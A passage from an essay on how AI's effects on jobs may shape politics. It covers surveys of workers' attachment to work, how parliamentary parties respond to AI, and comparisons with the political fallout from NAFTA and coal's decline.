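Expecting AI to harm jobs across one's industry was more clearly linked to political views. People who expected this were more pessimistic about AI's effect on their country's politics. In Britain, the only country where Jacobs asked further questions, they were also more likely to think the political and economic system was rigged. Those who worked mainly for pay or for purpose also favoured redistribution more. These are correlations in a sample of about 1,500 people, and people who are pessimistic about the economy may be pessimistic in general.

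Redistribution might not satisfy everyone. Jacobs asked workers how large a guaranteed income they would need to give up their job. Most would leave for an income that matched their salary, but 20 percent would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. Those shares were similar in low- and high-income households, so attachment to work is not limited to workers such as miners and machinists.

Workers who most valued status asked for the least, a median of 60 percent of their salary compared with 70 percent for those who worked mainly for pay. Losing a job can still be above all a loss of status, because 55 percent of the status group said they would start a business or look for another job, and so hoped to replace the status they gave up. Displaced workers who can't find another job can't hope to do the same.

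Parties rarely propose compensating workers for AI's effects on their jobs. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) classifies 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments from 2023 to April 2026. Of the responses that members proposed to AI's effects on work, 55 percent concerned investment or help with adoption, 22 percent regulation or limits, 21 percent training, and 2 percent compensation, such as unemployment insurance or a basic income.

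The radical right has not taken up the cause of workers threatened by AI. Of its speeches with a clear view on AI, more than 80 percent presented it as an opportunity, much like those of conservatives and liberals, and about a third mentioned threats. About nine in ten radical-left speeches described a threat, and the radical left was the only group of parties to prioritise limits on AI. Greens were split between limits and investment, while social democrats saw threats and opportunities about equally often but leaned towards investment.

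Voters seem to want more government action than parliaments are discussing. Chueri and Törnberg cite surveys in which people support slowing technological change, regulating AI and protecting jobs. Other research they review finds that workers at risk from automation tend to favour compensation but not necessarily education and training. These workers may expect retraining to lead to a job they wouldn't take, or they may doubt that the training would work. Chueri and Törnberg caution that the surveys and parliamentary speeches cover different countries and years, so they don't prove that parties are ignoring their voters.

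### How far the past applies to office workers

Studies of factories and mines are a poor guide to which party would gain from AI, because the workers exposed to AI are more often women, more educated and more urban than factory workers and miners. *Populism in Place* (Broz, Frieden and Weymouth 2020) traces the populist backlash to declining industrial regions, but clerks in Springfield, Illinois, may lose their jobs in a city that is otherwise doing reasonably well.

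In Jacobs's model, women's odds of intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party were about 20 percent lower than men's, and graduates' odds were about 40 percent lower than those of people without degrees. These differences in current voting intentions don't show how women or graduates would react to losing a job, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the surveys Choi and colleagues used, the move towards the Republicans was larger among men and people without degrees. Yet textiles and clothing were among the industries NAFTA hit hardest, most clothing workers were women, and the counties that lost many of these jobs still turned Republican.

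Baccini and Weymouth found that layoffs in service industries had no detectable effect on how counties voted in 2016. This is the closest thing to a test for office work, and it weighs against expecting a large political reaction. But their service category covers far more than offices, and those layoffs were not described as the end of a whole kind of work, as AI layoffs might be.

Coal's decline shifted the politics of whole counties, even though mining employed few workers, because residents felt that the industry belonged to them. Gazmararian counted a county as a coal county if mining provided more than 1 percent of its jobs. When he surveyed people at county fairs in Pennsylvania, the most common answer was that all ten of a person's closest contacts worked in fossil fuels. That was probably an exaggeration, and he used a convenience sample, but clerks in Springfield seem unlikely to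 say the same about clerical work. Without such ties, a clerk may see her layoff as a private misfortune.

Professionals could react more visibly than clerks because they have more money and easier access to journalists and politicians. Jacobs also found that work values were linked to views of AI at least as strongly among white-collar workers as among manual and service workers. But professionals are concentrated in large cities, where a shift to the left might change few seats. With single-member districts, a smaller shift among clerks in closely divided places could matter more.

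The finding most likely to apply to AI is that a political reaction can begin before many people lose their jobs. The voters Kurer studied were still employed, and Americans who disliked imports turned against the Democrats while NAFTA was new. So the small number of layoffs attributed to AI so far does not mean that its political effects will be small. But NAFTA dominated a presidential campaign, whereas in early 2026 only about six in every thousand parliamentary speeches linked AI to work.

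People's political response would then depend on whom they blame and which parties offer to do something about it. A clerk who blames her employer's use of AI would at present find the most support for limiting AI among radical left parties. If she blames immigrants or foreign competition, the radical right already offers her an answer, even though it welcomes AI. If she blames the government, she may vote for whichever party is out of power, as people do after many other economic troubles.
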